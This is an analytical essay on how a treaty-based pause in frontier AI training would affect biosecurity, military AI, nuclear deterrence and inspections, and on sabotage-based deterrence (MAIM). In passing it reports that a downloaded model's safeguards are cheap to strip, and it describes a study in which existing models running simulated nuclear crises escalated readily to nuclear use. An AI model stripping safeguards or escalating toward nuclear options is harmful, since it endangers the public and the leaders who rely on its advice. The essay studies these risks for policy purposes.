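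Companies that run models on their own computers could keep blocking dangerous requests and improve their filters during the pause. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, and removing its safeguards takes a tiny fraction of the 10^22 operations at which monitoring would start under the draft. Each capable model that a company releases for download before a pause would therefore add to the danger that remains during it.

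Specialised biology tools would mostly escape the draft treaty's limits too. Developers wouldn't have to declare models trained with fewer than 10^22 operations, and AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took roughly 3 × 10^21. A few of the largest biology models have passed 10^24, but the draft makes exceptions for safe, application-specific AI. Its technical body could test models trained under the treaty for dangerous abilities in particular fields and inspect their training data, but only if developers had declared them.

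If, without a pause, better models and tools raised the number of people able to carry out a biological attack by 30% a year, that number would nearly quadruple in five years. If a pause halved the growth rate, the number would still double. Health agencies and DNA synthesis companies would have more time to prepare, but they would still face a growing threat. A pause would also delay general models that might have helped them develop vaccines or spot outbreaks.

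### Would a pause weaken the case for biosecurity?

In his December message to the BWC Working Group, Guterres said technology was "outpacing the institutional capacity to govern it", according to Hürriyet Daily News. A pause would weaken that argument somewhat. A finance minister could reply that governments had dealt with the AI problem and that the new BWC bodies could wait.

The history of American rules on DNA synthesis suggests that such measures can outlast the AI policy that promoted them. The US government published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 led to stronger rules, under which researchers with federal money would have to buy from companies that screen. President Trump cancelled the AI order in January 2025. But in May, in an order mainly about risky research on pathogens, he gave officials 90 days to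 revise or replace the screening rules. They missed that deadline, though Trump's AI plan in July again called for compulsory screening at institutions with federal research money.

AI was out of the argument for only a few months, so this isn't a clean test. But it shows that some supporters of screening care about laboratory accidents and pandemics whatever happens to AI. There are other reasons for the wider convention too. Khotcholava (2026) writes in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* that the threats also include attacks on agriculture and materiel, and that reforms must cover the full range.

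A pause could strengthen the case for biosecurity measures, since governments would have officially agreed that advanced AI is dangerous while leaving capable models in circulation. The greater risk is that biosecurity would seem less urgent, which would do the most harm to proposals that still need funding and the least to rules already in force.

### Military AI that a pause would miss

Armed forces already use AI widely, mostly for purposes unrelated to launching nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes how American and Israeli forces used it to track and sort targets in the war with Iran that began in February 2026. American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. The essay also cites a study of over 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese armed forces, none of which concerned nuclear decisions.

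| Military use | Would a limit on training stop it? | Effect on nuclear danger |
|---|---|---|
| Software that finds targets in images | Mostly no, because it needs relatively few operations | Makes mobile missiles easier to find |
| Guidance for manoeuvring missiles | No | Shortens warning time |
| Existing language models as advisers | No | Could give leaders bad advice in a crisis |
| Future general models for planning, hacking or weapons design | Yes | Could threaten command systems or hidden forces |

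Hypersonic glide weapons may have their greatest effect on command systems. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to confirm an attack and decide how to respond. These weapons use AI-enabled navigation to manoeuvre around sensors and defences, which could cut that time to less than ten minutes. A pause on frontier training would not restore the lost time.

A pause would also leave in place the models that officials might consult in a crisis. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) put three existing models in charge of opposing countries in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models used nuclear weapons readily, and the other side backed down on its next turn in only 4 of 28 cases. Real leaders don't much want to hand over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the American and Chinese presidents have said that humans must make it, but the risk is that a tired adviser asks a model for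 options and takes the first one seriously.

A pause might still help here by giving armed forces time to learn the faults of the models they have. AI Frontiers argues that arms races are most dangerous at the start, when nobody understands the new weapons. Before the First World War, generals thought that railways and fast-firing guns favoured the attacker, and trench warfare proved them wrong. If new models arrive every few months, officers may never have time to understand them. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) return to their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings opportunities as well as risks. A pause would leave time to test which of these a given system brings.

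### Finding hidden missiles

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side believing that some of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as a threshold. An attacker gains from striking first only if the prize is worth more than

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*.

Here *π* is the chance that the first strike destroys the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage the attacker suffers if it doesn't, and *I* is the cost of mounting the attack. If *D* is 100 and *I* is 1, a strike with a 10% chance of success is justified only if the prize is worth at least 910. At 50% the prize has to be worth 102, and at 90% only about 12. So anything that makes hidden weapons easier to find makes an attack more tempting, long before success is certain.

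Existing software may already have this effect. Three hours after a satellite photographs a missile launcher that drives at 50 kilometres an hour, the launcher can be anywhere within 150 kilometres, an area of about 71,000 square kilometres if it can go in any direction. If software finds the launcher in the image within ten minutes, the search area is about 220 square kilometres. The crew can hide the launcher under trees or use decoys, but the pause would not protect them from faster image analysis, which does not need a frontier model.

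A pause could prevent a much larger jump. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) warn that a country with the only superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence altogether. Wildeford and Oscar Delaney are less worried. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, they argue that rivals could probably harden their nuclear systems enough to keep the ability to strike back. All four agree that surviving weapons matter, but they can't show how well those weapons would survive an AI that doesn't exist yet. A pause would remove a source of fear about the future for nuclear diplomats, but today's race between hiding weapons and finding them would continue.

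### Force under the draft treaty

Under Article XII of the MIRI draft, a member with credible evidence that any country or company is trying to build superintelligence may sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centre. This applies even to countries that never joined the treaty. Members should first try sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council, unless there is no time. A member that attacks must publish its reasons, may not take territory or overthrow a government, and must stop once the coalition has verified that the threat is over.

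The draft treats any unauthorised training above its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so an attacker would not have to prove what the developer intended. A country leaving the treaty must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over its large chip clusters or make them unusable. If it later resumed forbidden work, the remaining members could still attack it.

Members also promise not to retaliate against an action that follows these rules. The Executive Council reviews each action afterwards, though the United States or China could veto a finding against itself. Scher and colleagues argue that other agreements leave such threats implicit, and that stating them openly would deter violations and help prevent abuse. That seems right for a small country with a hidden cluster. But a nuclear power struck by missiles is very unlikely to hold back because it once signed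 a promise. If Russia stayed outside the treaty, it would not have made that promise.

### Sabotage without a treaty

In the 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed that countries use threats of this kind to restrain one another. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reason that no great power would let a rival gain permanent dominance through AI, so each would spy on the others' projects and disable any that came too close to achieving it. Because every power would expect this, fewer would try.

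Sabotage could start with secret interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks and physical strikes. The proposal recommends that governments explain these steps to each other in advance, build data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough to avoid mistakes. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that countries have sabotaged weapons programmes before. The Allies sabotaged Nazi Germany's nuclear work, and the United States and Israel used a cyberattack against Iran's.

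Data centres are vulnerable to attack. Iran hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during the 2026 war, and they were still offline months later, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that Iran chose them because they also served the American armed forces. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) connects the attacks to a broader Iranian strategy of responding to military power by inflicting economic damage. The strikes did not set off a nuclear crisis, but neither host country has nuclear weapons.

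Whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone is less clear. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American think tank, object that a country loses its programme whether it abandons the work or saboteurs destroy it. If saboteurs had a 70% chance of success, a government that kept going would have a 30% chance of winning, while one that stopped would have none. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project against attack would slow it down and that defiance would reveal the government's intentions. Their reply is a reason to think sabotage would be useful, but by making it they partly concede that the threat alone might not deter a government.

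Wildeford and Delaney object that MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work, such as reliable retaliation and knowing who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM needs neither, because it works by stopping a project before it succeeds. Their answer is stronger than the objection, but it also means the policy calls for attacking in peacetime, sometimes on uncertain evidence.

### From a suspicious data centre to a nuclear alert

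An invented case shows how a dispute could escalate. It assumes that the United States and China have signed the MIRI draft.

1. American satellites find a large site in western China that uses a lot of power and appears in no declaration. China has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. It says the site runs civilian cloud services.
2. The United States asks for an inspection. China blocks it in the Executive Council because the armed forces use part of the site.
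3. American hackers disable the cooling system. Chinese technicians find the intrusion and cannot tell whether the same people have entered nuclear command networks.
4. China disrupts an American data centre in return. US forces were using it, so Washington treats this as an attack on its military.
5. The United States fires conventional missiles at the Chinese site. Chinese officers cannot be sure what the missiles carry or where they are going, and send mobile nuclear launchers out of their bases.
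6. American satellites see the launchers leave, and American nuclear forces go on alert.

In this story, neither government wanted a nuclear crisis, and China may have been telling the truth about the site. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that nobody knows where countries' red lines on AI are, or whether AI companies and scientists would be lawful targets. Fujimoto and Benz relay a similar warning that if a military AI system caused an accident and the other side mistook it for aggression, the crisis would be exceedingly hard to calm.

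Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) is mainly concerned with false alarms. A country that stockpiles chips for a national cloud service might appear to be racing towards superintelligence. A country might also make a breakthrough with few chips, as DeepSeek did, and without warning. Arnold fears a spiral in which each side attacks because it expects the other to.

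False alarms could easily outnumber real violations. If intelligence agencies watched 200 large sites, two of which were breaking the rules, and flagged 90% of violators and 5% of innocent sites, they would flag about ten innocent sites and fewer than two guilty ones, so about 85% of the alarms would be false. If inspectors then cleared nine out of ten of the innocent sites that had been flagged, the share of false alarms would fall to about 35%. A verified pause would therefore be safer than MAIM without inspections, though Hendrycks and Khoja also want transparency and verification.

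Defenders of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) argue that critics blame it for dangers that any race for superintelligence would create. This argument has some merit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that both a race and a deterrence regime would raise the risk of nuclear escalation, but it reaches no conclusion about which would raise it more. A pause that both great powers wanted and allowed inspectors to check would probably carry less risk than either. If one of them shut the inspectors out, the pause would carry much the same risk as MAIM.

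### What bombing did to inspections in Iran

When Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. Iran had been restricting inspections since 2021, but inspectors could still visit its enrichment plants and measure the stock. They have not been to the bombed sites since the strikes, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026).

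Further attempts to restore access have failed. More nuclear facilities came under attack in the war that began on 28 February 2026. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, said inspections would go ahead (Deccan Chronicle's *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026)). Iran insisted that key sites would stay closed until a final agreement, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In October Grossi was at the Security Council, still asking for immediate access (Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026)). As of mid-November, the agency had inspected only the undamaged Bushehr power plant in the previous quarter (EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026)).

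Western governments accuse Iran of refusing to cooperate with inspectors. Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, says that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reverses cause and effect, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026) from the state broadcaster Press TV. Iran is still legally bound to accept inspections, and it may be using the attacks as an excuse to refuse them. Either way, the strikes damaged Iran's ability to enrich uranium and left inspectors knowing much less about the uranium it already had.

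The MIRI draft cites these strikes and the December 1998 bombing of Iraq as precedents for the use of force it proposes. UN weapons inspectors left Iraq just before that bombing and did not return for almost four years. Military defeat did force Iraq to admit inspectors in 1991, but nobody could impose such terms on a nuclear power.

Chips would be at least as easy to lose track of as uranium. If 1,000 H100s survived an attack on a data centre, their owner could load the 125 servers holding them onto a few trucks. Running elsewhere at half their peak speed, the chips would reach 10^24 operations, where the draft's ban starts, in about 23 days at 16-bit precision or about 12 days at 8-bit. Inspectors who had monitored the chips with serial numbers and cameras before the attack would then have to search for a small cluster in a country with strong reasons to hide it.

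A country whose data centre was bombed might expel IAEA inspectors too, even if the site had nothing to do with nuclear weapons, especially if it suspected that information from one inspectorate had helped someone choose targets. Other countries might then hesitate to give either body the exact location of their sites. India and Pakistan agreed in 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities, and have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992. A pause treaty could partly address the problem by giving the same protection to any data centre or nuclear plant that inspectors can still enter, so that admitting inspectors would make a country safer from attack.
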